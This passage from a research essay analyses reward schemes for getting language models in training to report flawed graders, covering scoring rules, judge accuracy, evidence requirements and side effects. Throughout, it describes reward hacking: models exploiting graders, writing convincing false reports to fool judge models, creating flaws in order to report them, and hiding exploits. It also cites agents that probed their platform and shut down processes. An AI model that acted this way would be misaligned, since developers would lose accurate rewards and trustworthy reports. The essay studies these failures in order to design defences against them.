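With a base rate r of 30%, a model still earns 0.09 for an appeal it knows is hopeless, because the payment also rewards being sure that a grader is sound. Setting r to 0 removes that reward. The payment is then the same as in the ladder of bets, and an honest appeal earns π² on average. It is also the same as Damani and colleagues' reward, with "upheld" in place of "correct". If appeals don't end the episode, the developer can also charge a fixed fee for each one. With a fee of 0.13, an appeal is worthwhile only when π is above 0.36.

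| Expected payment for an honest appeal | π = 0 | π = 0.1 | π = 0.5 | π = 0.9 | π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Brier score | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Improvement over a base rate of 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Improvement over a base rate of 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| The same, minus a fee of 0.13 | −0.13 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

The developer should subtract the base rate's score from the model's score, not divide by it. Weather forecasters often report the ratio, known as a *skill score*, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally improper. If the developer divided each appeal's improvement by the squared error of stating 30%, a model that was 50% sure would do best by stating about 16%. The distortion shrinks when one ratio covers many forecasts, but training rewards each appeal separately.

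The essay addresses silence by having the training code force an appeal at a random point in an episode. The model doesn't choose when these appeals happen, so it can't select only the hopeless cases, and the developer gets most of the benefit of scoring every episode by scoring only a small sample.

The essay's deduction applies when a model states a high probability that it had previously kept to itself. This penalizes the model for stating the probability as well as for withholding it earlier, so the model has a reason to understate it. If the developer pays the Brier score minus half of the stated probability, for example, a model that is 90% sure does best by stating 65%. With a larger deduction, it would do best by stating an even lower probability.

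The developer can avoid this by basing the deduction on the check's result. The forced statement is scored by the ordinary Brier rule, and the developer separately subtracts a fixed amount if the grader proves to be flawed and the model had not voluntarily reported it. The forced statement doesn't affect this deduction, so the model still scores best on average by answering honestly. If the developer forces appeals in 10% of silent episodes and subtracts 2 for each unreported flaw, the average deduction for silence is 0.2π. In the first example, this lowers the cut-off for a voluntary report from 0.36 to 0.31. The drawback is that a model loses as much for overlooking a flaw as for hiding it.

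All of these amounts come from calculation. Nobody appears to have trained a model to report flawed graders under any of the three repairs.

### When only some statements are checked

Computing a Brier score requires knowing whether the grader was really flawed, and checks are expensive. The developer can check a random share q of statements, divide the scores of those statements by q, and pay nothing for the rest. As with bonuses, the division leaves the expected payment unchanged, which keeps it the same size relative to the rewards for honest work and exploits. A proper rule stays proper with or without the division.

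Checking fewer appeals makes the payment noisier. Suppose an appeal has a 90% chance of success, and the model reports that chance honestly and is paid for its improvement over a base rate of 0. If the developer checks every appeal, the payment is 0.99 or −0.81, with an average of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.54. If the developer checks one in ten and multiplies the payments by ten, the model receives 9.9, −8.1 or, most often, nothing. The average is still 0.81, but the standard deviation rises to 2.97.

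Noise of this size can hide the incentive to be accurate. A model that states 100% instead of 90% loses only 0.01 on average. If the developer checks every statement, the standard error of the average payment falls to 0.01 after about 2,900 statements. If the developer checks one in ten, this takes about 88,000 statements, including 8,800 checked ones. Training doesn't estimate averages in exactly this way, but the comparison suggests that it will correct large exaggerations long before it corrects small errors.

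The developer can reduce the noise by paying every statement what an honest one would earn, which is ρ², and correcting that amount when it checks the statement. The correction is the difference between the actual score and ρ², divided by q. The average payment doesn't change, and the standard deviation in the example falls from 2.97 to 1.71. But unchecked statements now earn something, so a false claim of certainty earns 1 until a check exposes it. The scheme therefore becomes dangerous if the checks stop, as do bonuses paid on trust.

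A developer will also be tempted to check confident reports more often. Suppose the chance of a check equals the stated probability ρ, and the developer pays the unadjusted score only after a check. A model that is 60% sure then earns the most on average by stating 80%, because a higher stated probability is more likely to be checked and paid. Dividing the score by that report's chance of being checked removes this incentive. Every report must then have some chance of being checked, and payments for low stated probabilities that are rarely checked will be very noisy.

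### A belief about the judge

In practice, the score depends on the verdict of a judge, which may be a person or another model, rather than on whether the grader is actually flawed. A model therefore earns the most on average by stating the probability that the judge will uphold its report. If the judge upholds 90% of true reports and 20% of false ones, the model should state 90% when it is certain of a flaw and 20% when it is certain there is none.

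If the two rates are the same for every report, the developer can recover π by subtracting 0.2 from the statement and dividing by 0.7, so a statement of 55% corresponds to a belief of 50%. Real judges are unlikely to be this consistent. Suppose a certain kind of false claim persuades the judge 70% of the time and the model has learned this. Under the rule that pays nothing for hopeless appeals, the model can make the claim, state 70%, and expect 0.49, compared with 0.05 for honest work on the hard task. The model would still look well calibrated in the developer's records, because 70% of these appeals succeed.

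The essay notes that its scores calibrate each part of the system only to the behaviour of the other parts, and it proposes sending doubtful appeals up a hierarchy of stronger judges. The developer can also apply the most reliable check available to a random sample and score statements only against that check. The model then has a reason to predict the result of that check, but a low check rate adds noise.

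### Rewarding a set of flags together

Sometimes a model has many items to judge at once, such as the separate tests in a suite. *Recall* is the share of items of one kind that the model labels correctly. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) use recall to train a 4-billion-parameter model that reads the record of an agent's work and marks each step as correct or incorrect.

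They multiply the recall on correct steps by the recall on incorrect steps, so marking every step as correct, or every step as incorrect, scores zero. They had considered averaging the two recalls, but marking every step as correct would then score 0.5 without finding any mistake. After training, the model located the first mistake in a run more accurately than much larger general-purpose models did.

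The same product could set the reward for reports about tests. Suppose a suite has 20 tests, 4 of them flawed, and the model flags 3 of the flawed tests and 2 of the 16 sound ones. Its recall is 0.75 on the flawed tests and 0.875 on the sound ones, so it earns their product, 0.66. Flagging all 20 tests or none of them would earn nothing.

Two details weaken that protection. The product has no meaning when a run contains no mistakes, so Rahman and colleagues reward the model for flagging no steps on those runs. If 70% of suites were clean, a model that never flagged anything would earn the full step reward 70% of the time. The product is also zero until the model finds at least one real mistake, so a whole group of attempts can receive the same reward and give the model nothing to learn from. Rahman and colleagues therefore give the product a weight of 0.7 and add 0.3 for judging correctly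 whether the run contains any mistake, which means that flagging every step of a failed run earns 0.3.

The product isn't a proper scoring rule, since the model states no probabilities and the value of each flag depends on the others. In the 20-test example, flagging one more test is worthwhile if that test has at least an 18% chance of being flawed, but this threshold changes with the number of flawed tests and the flags already placed. The reward also requires correct labels for the whole set, so it can be used only with planted flaws and with graders that somebody has already audited.

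## What makes a report cheap to check and hard to fake?

A developer can change s and v, the rates at which checks uphold true and false reports, by deciding what a report must contain. The payment rules so far treat both rates as fixed. If the model has to submit something that only a flawed grader makes possible, such as a wrong answer that passes, most false reports fail the check and v falls towards zero. On the hard task, where honest work earns 0.05 and checks uphold 90% of true reports, the developer needs no penalty for rejected reports once v is 4.5% or less.

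### Evidence that only a true claimant has

*Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design* (Bull and Watson, 2002) gives the example of an archaeologist who may have found a rare coin. He can show the coin to a court only if he has it, so a court that pays only when it sees the coin doesn't need to punish liars. But the court can't pay him for having found nothing, because he could hide the coin.

*Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) studies rules for people whose true situation limits what they can claim. It shows that a designer can still get every workable result by asking for the truth and making honesty each person's best choice, provided that whenever A can pass as B and B can pass as C, A can also pass as C.

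Suppose a model with a sound grader can fake evidence that the grader accepts wrong work, but not that it rejects right work. Suppose also that a model whose grader accepts wrong work can fake evidence that the grader rejects right work. The developer can then safely pay only for evidence that a grader rejects right work, so a model whose grader accepts wrong work must misreport the fault to earn the bonus. Bull and Watson argue that real evidence usually avoids this problem, for example when people can hand over every document they have. Singh and Wittman (2001) suspected that Green and Laffont's condition was too restrictive.

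A designer only has to detect lies that could leave the liar better off than telling the truth. *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo, 2019) shows how to find which claims need verification when nobody can make payments. A model can lie by reporting a sound grader as broken or by staying silent about a broken one. If a true report earns more than exploiting the broken grader, the model gains nothing by staying silent, so the developer only has to detect false reports about sound graders.

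Real evidence is rarely perfect. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, study tests that each kind of claimant passes with some probability, such as s or v. Claimants can also fail on purpose, as a good pianist can play badly, so a developer can't safely pay a model for failing to find a flaw. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) finds that people can still be induced to report their own ability honestly when checks are noisy, if the designer can give negative grades. This requires more checks, makes grades less accurate, or both. The penalty L is one such negative grade.

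Evidence can also remove the need to check at random or commit to a check rate. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2017) prove that neither helps the designer in a certain class of problems with evidence. In practice, if a program can run the evidence in each grader report for a few cents, the developer can check every report.

### What the model could submit

Under the February 2026 proposal, a model would explain the exploit and submit two short, obviously wrong answers. The answers differ by a few lines, and only one passes. In the maze example, one program could do nothing, and the other could do nothing except define its own `check_answer`. The developer verifies that the exploit caused the pass by running the grader on both answers and having a judge confirm that the added lines match the explanation.

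A model could fake such a pair by solving the maze and then breaking one line of the solution. A sound grader would fail the broken version and pass the original, so to catch the fake, the judge has to notice that the passing program solves the maze. The developer could make this trick much harder by supplying the do-nothing program and letting the model add only a few lines. The proposal doesn't include this step, and nobody appears to have tested it.

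Demanding evidence also lowers s, because a model may know about a flaw without being able to demonstrate it. Before reinforcement learning, when Bottman and Oblomkov's two code models claimed a bug, only 73.5% of the inputs one model offered as evidence made the program fail, and 70.8% of the other's. Practice may help, since training that rewarded only valid proofs on the logic puzzles raised the share that were valid from 77% to 86% in one model and from 66% to 77% in another.

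Under the February proposal, if a demonstration fails, the report would go to a second model trained to exploit graders. The developer would accept the report if that model makes the exploit work and the judges agree that the exploit matches the report. The choice of second model could matter. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The team found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning. When they trained models directly on examples of reward hacking, the GPT-OSS models began exploiting other coding problems much more readily than the Qwen 3 models did.

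In the online discussion of the proposal that lets a model see its score first, a commenter suggested a different demonstration. The model writes instructions for using the exploit, and the developer gives them to a weaker model to use on randomly chosen tasks. Suppose the weaker model normally passes 10% of these tasks, and the developer upholds a report if it passes at least eight of ten with the instructions. The developer would then uphold a report of an exploit that works 90% of the time in 93% of cases, and a report with useless instructions less than once in a million.

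Good advice could also meet the standard, since instructions that explain a reliable way to find the shortest path might raise the weaker model's score without exploiting anything. The commenter would therefore also require the weaker model to agree that the instructions describe an exploit, but a misleading report could influence that judgment. For an exploit that works on any task, the commenter suggests using a task on which honest work can't earn any reward, so that a pass has to come from the exploit. An exploit that works only on some tasks needs a different test, and the model would have to say how to find those tasks.

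The model could also supply a repair. If the instructions no longer raise scores after the repair, that is further evidence that the report identified the cause. But a repair written by the model could introduce new behaviour into the grader, so it might be safer to have the model write brief advice and a trusted model make the change.

Another commenter proposed having models report access they shouldn't have, such as a readable answer file or an open internet connection. A program can check these reports against the list of permissions, without a judge. The developer could also put a long random string in each protected file. A model that quotes the string has almost certainly read the file, and it can show this without using the answers.

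This evidence proves that a model has access, but not that the access affects its scores. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. A developer could test an access report the same way, by blocking the route and measuring the change in scores. Access reports don't cover exploits that stay within the model's permissions, such as submitting a new `check_answer`.

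The August 2026 essay on a right of appeal covers tasks that the model can't complete as written. If a file is missing, the model names it and a program looks for it. The program should search a fresh copy of the task, since the model could have deleted the file. If the instructions are ambiguous, the model asks the smallest question that would settle the matter. In the pandas task described earlier, it would ask which exact sentence the warning should contain. A program can confirm that the sentence in the hidden test doesn't appear in the description, but a judge still has to decide whether the description gave enough information.

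### Wrong work that passes and right work that fails

One input on which a program fails is enough to prove that a grader was wrong to accept it. Proving that a grader was wrong to reject a program is harder, because no number of passed tests can prove that the program is right in general.

If a grader tests a fast numerical routine on only three input sizes, a model can pass with a program that works only on those sizes. The model can report this flaw by naming a fourth size on which the program gives a wrong answer. The developer can then check the report by running the program once on that size and comparing the result with that of a slow, reliable routine. For this kind of flaw, the model could also submit a pair of near-identical wrong answers, instructions for a weaker model, or proof of forbidden access.

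To show that a grader rejects correct work, the model could submit two correct answers that differ only in a detail the task leaves open. In the pylint problem, one version would call the helper function `get_annotation` and the other would use a different name. If only the first passes, the test depends on the name. A judge would still have to confirm that both versions are correct and that the task description doesn't require the name. The model may also be unable to write the passing version, because it can't see what the hidden test requires.

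Some graders that reject correct work are easier to expose. If a mathematics grader marks 1/2 as wrong because the stored answer is 0.5, an independent program can confirm that the two are equal. If a grader fails every answer, the developer can confirm this by running the reference solution. In other cases, s will probably be lower and v higher for reports of rejected correct work than for reports of accepted incorrect work. A developer should measure s and v separately for the two kinds of report, because a bonus and penalty that suit one may not suit the other.

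### Cheap checks first

The February proposal's committee of judge models and the appeal essay's hierarchy of judges both leave the final decision to a human.

Suppose a judge model costs $0.10 per report and can uphold a report, reject it or call it doubtful. It upholds 60% of true reports, rejects 10% and doubts 30%. For spurious reports, the figures are 2%, 78% and 20%. A human costs $5 per report and upholds 95% of true reports and 5% of spurious ones. If the human sees only the doubtful reports, then

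s = 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.885

v = 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.03

If 80% of reports are true, 28% of all reports reach the human, and the average cost is $1.50. The last column below gives the workable bonuses on the hard task when the developer checks every report and imposes no penalty.

| Procedure | s | v | Cost per report | Workable bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model, doubtful reports upheld | 90% | 22% | $0.10 | none |
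| Judge model, doubtful reports rejected | 60% | 2% | $0.10 | 1.67 to 2.50 |
| Judge model, then human for doubtful reports | 88.5% | 3% | $1.50 | 1.13 to 1.67 |
| Human for every report | 95% | 5% | $5.00 | none |

The cheapest workable procedure rejects every doubtful report, but it also rejects 40% of true ones. For 300 reports, adding a human reviewer costs $420 and recovers about 68 true reports, or about $6 each. That is worthwhile if most of the recovered reports describe different flaws that the developer wants to fix.

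Ball and Kattwinkel's method can compare two checks without specifying the bonus or penalty. If a developer using the two-stage check also upheld a random 13% of the reports it rejects, the developer would accept 90% of true reports, the same as with the judge model that upholds doubtful reports, but only 16% of spurious ones instead of 22%. The two-stage check is therefore better than that judge model for any bonus and penalty, if cost is ignored. No similar random adjustment can rank the two-stage check against the human alone.

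The calculation assumes that the human finds doubtful reports no harder to check than others. If the human wrongly accepts 20% of the spurious reports that the judge is unsure about, v rises to 6%, and a bonus works on the hard task only with a small penalty.

Committees of judges depend on a similar assumption. If three judges each uphold 90% of true reports and 20% of spurious ones, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote upholds 97% of true reports and 10% of spurious ones. But Wong and colleagues found that exploits that fooled the judge used in training also fooled other judges, so a committee of similar models may improve accuracy much less.

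To guard against persuasive reports, the essay has one judge decide twice, first before reading the appeal, or knowing only what kind of appeal it is, and again after reading it. Another judge compares the two decisions. The February proposal would also let judges question a copy of the model that wrote the report. Theory gives some support for questioning in rounds. *Mechanism design with partial state verifiability* (Deneckere and Severinov, 2008) finds that when the designer has no way to punish someone, gradual disclosure of evidence makes more outcomes possible. Bull and Watson find that a single round is enough if everyone can present their full evidence at once, so questioning is most likely to help when reports have to be short.

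### Testing the judges with sound graders

A developer can measure v by including some graders it knows are sound. Every report about one of these *seeded* graders is spurious, and the developer can send it to the judges without telling them it is spurious. Suppose the model makes 1,000 attempts at tasks with seeded graders and files 40 reports, of which the judges uphold 6. The rate of spurious reports is 4%, and the estimate of v is 15%. With so few reports, the true v could plausibly be between 7% and 29%.

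If the model seldom files false reports, the developer can barely measure v. The developer could have another model write false reports about the seeded graders and test the judges on them. This would show how vulnerable the judges are before the trained model finds their weaknesses.

False reports can be common even when v is low. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two models using a check that no false bug claim could pass. When the expected reward for a bug claim was twice the reward for calling a program correct, the models recognised correct programs about as often as before training. When it was three times as large, they recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs. Training had made them more likely to claim bugs in buggy programs, and this tendency spread to correct ones. A developer therefore needs to measure both v and the rate of false reports.

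Seeded graders are useful only if they are sound. The February proposal would choose ones that had resisted models trained to exploit graders, even on harder versions of the task, but those models could have missed a flaw. If 1% of the seeded graders have an undiscovered flaw, and the model reports all of those and falsely reports 1% of the rest, about half of its reports on seeded graders are true, so the developer should run the evidence before penalizing the model. Resistance to exploits also doesn't show that a grader accepts all correct work, so the developer has to audit for that separately.

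An audited random sample gives a less precise warning. If the audit finds that 30% of graders are flawed but the model reports 45%, at least a third of the reported graders must be sound. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* shows how useful such knowledge can be in its own setting, where knowing the exact distribution of ability nearly eliminates the need for checks, but it adds that a designer is unlikely to know this exactly.

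### Does training teach the model to fool the judge?

A commenter in the same online discussion raised the main objection to using judge models. A model rewarded whenever a judge accepts its report will learn to write reports that the judge accepts, whether or not they are true. The commenter compared this with how models trained on human preferences can learn to exploit errors in the learned reward.

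A low average v offers limited protection. Take, for example, the earlier payments for the hard task, a bonus of 5 and a penalty of 2 with a quarter of reports checked. Under these payments, v can be as high as about 31%. Suppose nine in ten spurious reports are clumsy, and the judge upholds 5% of the clumsy ones. The rest contain convincing but invented details, and the judge upholds 60% of those.

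The average v is only 10.5%, but a convincing false report is worth 0.55, compared with 0.05 for honest work, so training reinforces convincing false reports from the start. As they become more common, v rises towards 60% even though the judge hasn't changed. The developer therefore has to base the rewards on the most convincing kind of false report the model is likely to find.

In Wong and colleagues' runs with a judge model, the surviving exploits became harder for the judge to detect, which supports part of the objection. But the models weren't writing reports, so the runs don't show how quickly v would rise.

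One response is to base the verdict on a program's result as much as possible. A model's arguments can't change whether a permission check finds a forbidden file, although the model might find an error in the program. Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment shows that reinforcement learning can work with such evidence, but their programs were short and the developer had a correct version of each one. Nobody appears to have tested whether such checks keep v low for reports about graders.

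Human confirmation is another safeguard. Under the February proposal, the developer may restart training from an earlier version if a human concludes that the model tricked the judges. This limits the damage only if humans review reports quickly. The commenter pointed out that models make many attempts in parallel, so people might have to review many reports before false ones stopped. The commenter added that a single report could halt training if the developer waits for every verdict.

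The developer could also keep improving the judges. The essay on appeals suggests keeping an archive of past tricks and choosing judges at random from a varied group. Judges trained this way could become too suspicious and reject true reports, which would lower s. According to the essay, the defence is also likely to weaken as models improve, because a model can generate any number of new attempts while judges need people to label the difficult cases. Seeding sound graders would reveal a rise in v, as long as the model still filed enough false reports about them. These replies are plausible, but there is no evidence for any of them from a full reporting scheme.

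### Flaws that nobody can demonstrate

Some graders are *reward models*, which score answers according to learned preferences and may favour long or flattering ones. According to the proposal that lets a model see its score first, the method probably would not transfer easily to reward models, because their judgments are harder to dispute and their faults harder to repair.

A model could submit two answers with the same content, one of them padded with repetition. If the padded answer scores higher, length affects the score, but the reward model may still be right, because readers may prefer a fuller explanation. To check, the developer could ask people to compare 200 such pairs. If people choose the longer answer 48% of the time and the reward model chooses it 90% of the time, the difference is far too large to be chance. At $0.50 per comparison, this costs $100, which might be reasonable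 for a bias that affects thousands of tasks but not for a complaint about one score.

In other cases, informed people will disagree about whether an answer deserved its score. The essay suggests marking these episodes as unresolved and sometimes leaving them out of the training update. This avoids rewarding a complaint just for being persuasive, but an accurate complaint also earns nothing. A model that exploits the reward model's preferences still gets full reward if nobody reports the exploit, so a bonus that requires proof gives the model no reason to disclose it.

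## Can the bonus be paid without teaching models to hunt for flaws?

A bonus can satisfy every condition so far and still make it worthwhile for a model to search for flaws in graders. The inequalities assume the model has already noticed or at least suspects a flaw. Before that point, it can spend effort searching for one instead of doing the task, and training will reinforce whichever earns more reward.

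### When searching pays

Suppose 10% of graders are flawed, a search finds the flaw half the time, and searching lowers the chance of honest success by 3 percentage points. A true report has to be worth about one full score on average, or the model would do better to exploit the flaw. Searching then earns 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 per attempt and costs 0.03. In general, it pays when

fd > c

where f is the share of graders that are flawed, d is the chance that a search finds the flaw, and c is the honest success lost by searching.

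If a report replaces an answer, the gain from searching is smaller, because the model gives up whatever the answer would have earned. This hardly matters on the hard task, where honest work earns 0.05. On the maze, where honest work earns 0.6, it cuts the gain from 0.05 to about 0.02, and searching is no longer worthwhile. Models are therefore most likely to search for flaws on tasks they can rarely solve.

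The result also depends heavily on f, the share of tasks with a flaw. If the only flaw were the one that Du and colleagues counted in 2.5% of their tasks, a model would lose more points by searching than it gained. If f were 30%, OpenAI's estimate for SWE-Bench Pro, the model could gain more than it lost even if searching took away 14 points.

The bonus is only partly responsible for this. Training on the score alone already rewards a model for finding a flaw it can exploit, and a bonus at the floor makes that discovery worth no more than before. But the bonus also gives the model a reason to look for flaws that nobody can exploit, such as tests that reject correct work. It can also undo some of the benefit of silent audits. If audits cut the value of an exploit to 0.2, searching for one earns 0.01 and isn't worth the effort. If the developer doesn't trust the audits and still sets the bonus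 as if an exploit were worth 1, searching becomes worth the effort again.

### Pay directs attention

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who divide their attention among several tasks. If effort is equally burdensome on every task, a worker will do two tasks only if a little more effort would earn the same on either. Otherwise, the worker shifts effort to the better-paid task. The paper's main example is paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics expected to draw effort away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

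The same reasoning predicts how long a model will search. Suppose every ten steps of searching lower honest success by 3 points (0.03) and halve the chance that a flaw stays hidden. With 10% of graders flawed, the first ten steps add 0.05 to expected reward and the next ten add 0.025, so only the first ten are worthwhile. With 30% flawed, the first four blocks of ten steps add 0.15, 0.075, 0.0375 and 0.019. Thirty steps are then worthwhile, and the model loses 9 points of honest success on sound graders too.

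When an important task can't be measured, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a fixed wage may be best, because people do some work without extra pay and will divide it as the employer prefers. Training has no equivalent, since a reward that is the same for every attempt teaches the model nothing. Their other remedies carry over better, but each has a cost:

- Lowering the pay for searching would mean a smaller bonus, and below the floor the model goes back to exploiting flaws.
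- Raising the pay for honest work would also raise the pay for exploits, because a flawed grader can't tell them apart.
- Limiting the steps a model may spend examining the grader would reduce hunting, but the model would also find fewer flaws.
- Giving the search to a separate model would let the developer reward the two jobs differently. The developer would have to train a second model, and the first would still come across flaws in its own work.

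A developer may not want to completely suppress a model's search for flaws. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning across many environments, says "the policy is the most thorough auditor" (the policy is the model in training). Many kinds of flaw were first discovered through the model's attempts, not through code reviews. But in 25 environments, some agents also probed the platform itself, and ended their own sessions by shutting down essential processes or moving system libraries. A bonus for finding flaws could encourage more of this.

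### Flaws made to order

The remaining distortions come from how a developer counts and pays for flaws. No published experiment appears to have tested them in a reporting scheme, so the arguments and remedies here are based on reasoning rather than experimental evidence.

A model could create a flaw to report it. If it can edit the test files, it can make a test accept anything and then submit accurate evidence that the test is broken. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that when workers can waste effort manipulating a performance measure, the best pay balances that waste against the real work the pay motivates. Here the developer can do better by running the evidence on a fresh copy of the task, as with reports of missing files.

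This method requires a fresh copy for every report checked, and it loses some true reports. *Avalon-M1* lists 24 environments in which agents interfered with one another through shared files, counters or graders. A fresh copy running alone would not reproduce such a flaw. A fresh copy also doesn't help if the model wrote the grader. The developer could refuse to pay a model for flaws in its own graders, but would then lose reports from the model with the most information about them.

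### One flaw, many claims

All eight attempts in a group may report the same flaw. The developer learns little from the last seven reports, but splitting the smallest workable bonus eight ways would make training favour the exploit again. With a quarter of reports checked, no penalty, and checks that uphold 90% of true reports, that bonus is 4.44. After the split, each report would earn 0.56 if a check upheld it, and 0.125 on average.

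Paying only the earliest report has the same effect, because a model can't know which of its parallel attempts will finish first. The developer therefore has to pay every duplicate report in full for as long as the flawed grader stays in use. Withdrawing the task after the first confirmed report limits the number of duplicates. The proposal that lets a model see its score first recommends keeping spare environments ready to replace withdrawn tasks, since repairs could otherwise hold up training.

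A model could also turn one flaw into several reports. In the maze example, a submission can replace `check_answer` and any other function that the grader loaded before the submission. Reporting three of these functions separately would earn three bonuses, although loading the submission first would fix them all. The developer could repair the first flaw, rerun the evidence for the other reports, and pay only for those whose evidence still works, but payment would have to wait for the repair.

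Paying at most one bonus per attempt is simpler, but it gives the model no reason to report a second flaw. The August 2026 essay on a right of appeal describes a related danger, that a model could admit to a minor exploit while hiding the one that earned its score, and therefore calls for complete confessions. To enforce that, the developer would have to inspect the rest of any attempt that contains a report, which adds to the cost of each check.

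Holding a flaw back for a later attempt is less of a concern in ordinary training. An exploit that works 100 times could earn more in total than one report that leads to a repair, but training doesn't reward an attempt for what later attempts earn. Agents would have a reason to wait if they kept notes between attempts and the developer rewarded them for the whole series, or if the bonus grew the longer a flaw went unreported. Clearing the notes and keeping the bonus constant would remove both incentives, but without notes, agents might miss flaws that take several attempts to find.

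### Better reporters may be better cheats

A model that practises finding and demonstrating exploits will probably get better at both. The February 2026 proposal acknowledges this and warns that dishonest users could take advantage of the skill. Greater skill also makes searching for flaws worthwhile for longer. With the original numbers, searching stops being worthwhile for the model once repairs reduce the share of flawed graders below 6%. If practice raises the chance of finding a flaw from 50% to 80%, searching remains worthwhile until the share falls below 3.75%.

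The proposal tries to avoid this by explicitly asking for reports during training, in the hope that the model will then look for flaws mainly when asked. But in the EleutherAI team's reinforcement learning runs, models learned to exploit graders very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Telling every model to test its environment for flaws may therefore teach much of the skill at exploiting graders that the developer wants to contain.

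### Paying for the report separately

Most of these problems arise because one reward covers the whole attempt. Standard GRPO gives every part of an attempt the same advantage, so a bonus for the report also reinforces the search that led to it. An online commenter on the see-the-score proposal suggested prompting the model, after the task ends, to report any exploits it knows of, and having the bonus for a valid report reinforce only the text written after that prompt.

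The model then has no reason to weigh the report against the exploit. Its choice at the end is between reporting and saying that there is nothing to report, which earns 0. A true report earns more than that, and a spurious one less, when

(1 − s)L/s < B < (1 − v)L/v

If checks uphold 90% of true reports (s = 0.9) and 20% of spurious ones (v = 0.2), and the penalty L is 1, any bonus between 0.11 and 4 works. This range no longer depends on the value of the exploit, the honest score or the check rate. A bonus of 1 works for both the hard task and the maze, and up to eight duplicate reports can split it, because an eighth of it is still above the minimum. The penalty is now essential, because a model no longer gives up its honest score by filing a spurious report. Without the penalty, filing one would raise the model's expected reward unless checks caught every spurious report.

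Rare checks also do less harm when the rewards are separate. With a single reward and a quarter of reports checked, a lone true report in a group of eight has an average normalized advantage of about −1.46. With separate rewards, an unchecked report earns the same as silence and causes no update, so the average rises to about +0.53.

OpenAI has trained models in a similar way. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second output, which the model writes after its answer and whose reward depends only on honesty. Barak, Wu and colleagues compare it to a tip line where a model can turn itself in and still keep the reward from its misbehaviour.

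They argue that this can work even with a poor judge. Suppose an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing and an exploit has a 50% chance, so the exploit is the better choice during the task. A lie in the confession might also fool the judge half the time, but honesty earns more reward on average if the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time. Showing how an exploit worked should be much easier than solving the original problem.

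Barak and colleagues tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. Models had to write sentences with a set number of words, and they learned to fool the judge by putting the required number after each sentence, whatever its real length. During training, the judge became worse at noticing these failures in the answers, but the confessions, which the same weak model judged, became more accurate and eventually admitted the failures nearly every time.

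This is the closest evidence for separate payment, but a confession describes the model's own conduct, not the grader. A model whose correct work fails a bad test has nothing to confess. Barak and colleagues also found that models more often failed to confess when they were confused than when they had misbehaved on purpose. Models sometimes volunteer information about exploits anyway. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports that in two of four incidents in which agents gamed their scores, the agents' own notes or messages mentioned the exploit before the operator found it.

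Accepting reports only after the task ends also has a drawback. Barak and colleagues point out that confessions report misbehaviour but don't prevent it. An agent whose files are missing would have to keep working on an impossible task until it ended before it could earn a bonus for reporting the problem, and it could do damage in the meantime. The appeal essay would let the model suspend the task at any point.

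### What to do with the work before the report

The developer still has to decide whether to reinforce the task part of a reported exploit with the flawed grader's reward, drop it from the training update, or penalize it.

*Steering RL Training*, which describes Wong and colleagues' earlier trial, compares these treatments. In that trial, the models didn't write reports, and a monitor with perfect information identified the exploits.

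| Treatment of the task part | Exploits after training | Likely lesson if exploits are reported |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforce it | 79% | Use the exploit, then admit it |
| Drop it | 0.9% | Little about reported exploits; unreported ones still pay |
| Penalize it | about 0% | Avoid the exploit, or avoid reporting it |

Reinforcing the task part keeps reports free of consequences, but it trains the model to exploit graders until somebody repairs them. The commenter thought this might be acceptable with *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that exploits are allowed, so that it may be less inclined to use them once the instruction is removed. The commenter still expected some of the habit to remain. In *Steering RL Training*, inoculation protected only partially, and the amount of protection varied widely between runs. The prompt that protected best also harmed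 the model's programming ability the most.

Penalties look best in the table because the monitor found every exploit without the model's help. If the developer learns of an exploit only from the report, the penalty falls on the attempts that led to honest reports. The commenter therefore opposed penalties, which might teach a model to use exploits in ways that make it less likely to report them afterwards.

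Suppose an unreported exploit earns 1 and a reported one earns −1. If the model reports 80% of its plainly written exploits, they earn −0.6 on average. If it reports only 40% of the exploits it described to itself as legitimate shortcuts, those earn +0.2 on average, so training favours them. The commenter doubted that a model could mislead itself so reliably, because the same model writes the report and can see the whole attempt, and training on reports would counteract this.

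Dropping the task part has a weaker form of the same problem. It doesn't discourage either kind of exploit, but 60% of the disguised ones go unreported and receive a reward, compared with 20% of the plain ones. The commenter still leaned towards dropping it, since the developer can safely reward work on the task once the grader is repaired. However, a model that expects its work to be dropped has no incentive to do the task.

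Dropping attempts can also distort the rest of the update. In one run in *Steering RL Training*, an inaccurate monitor removed more than half of the attempts, and exploits it missed came to dominate the remaining ones. A scheme that drops every reported exploit could have the same problem if some exploits go unreported.

The appeal essay would penalize the task part when a separate verifier and the model's confession identify the same exploit. To avoid discouraging reports, the developer could penalize every exploit the verifier finds by itself, whether or not the model reports it, and drop those that only a report reveals. A report would then never lead to a penalty, although the model could still lose its task reward by reporting.

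### Can the two rewards stay separate?

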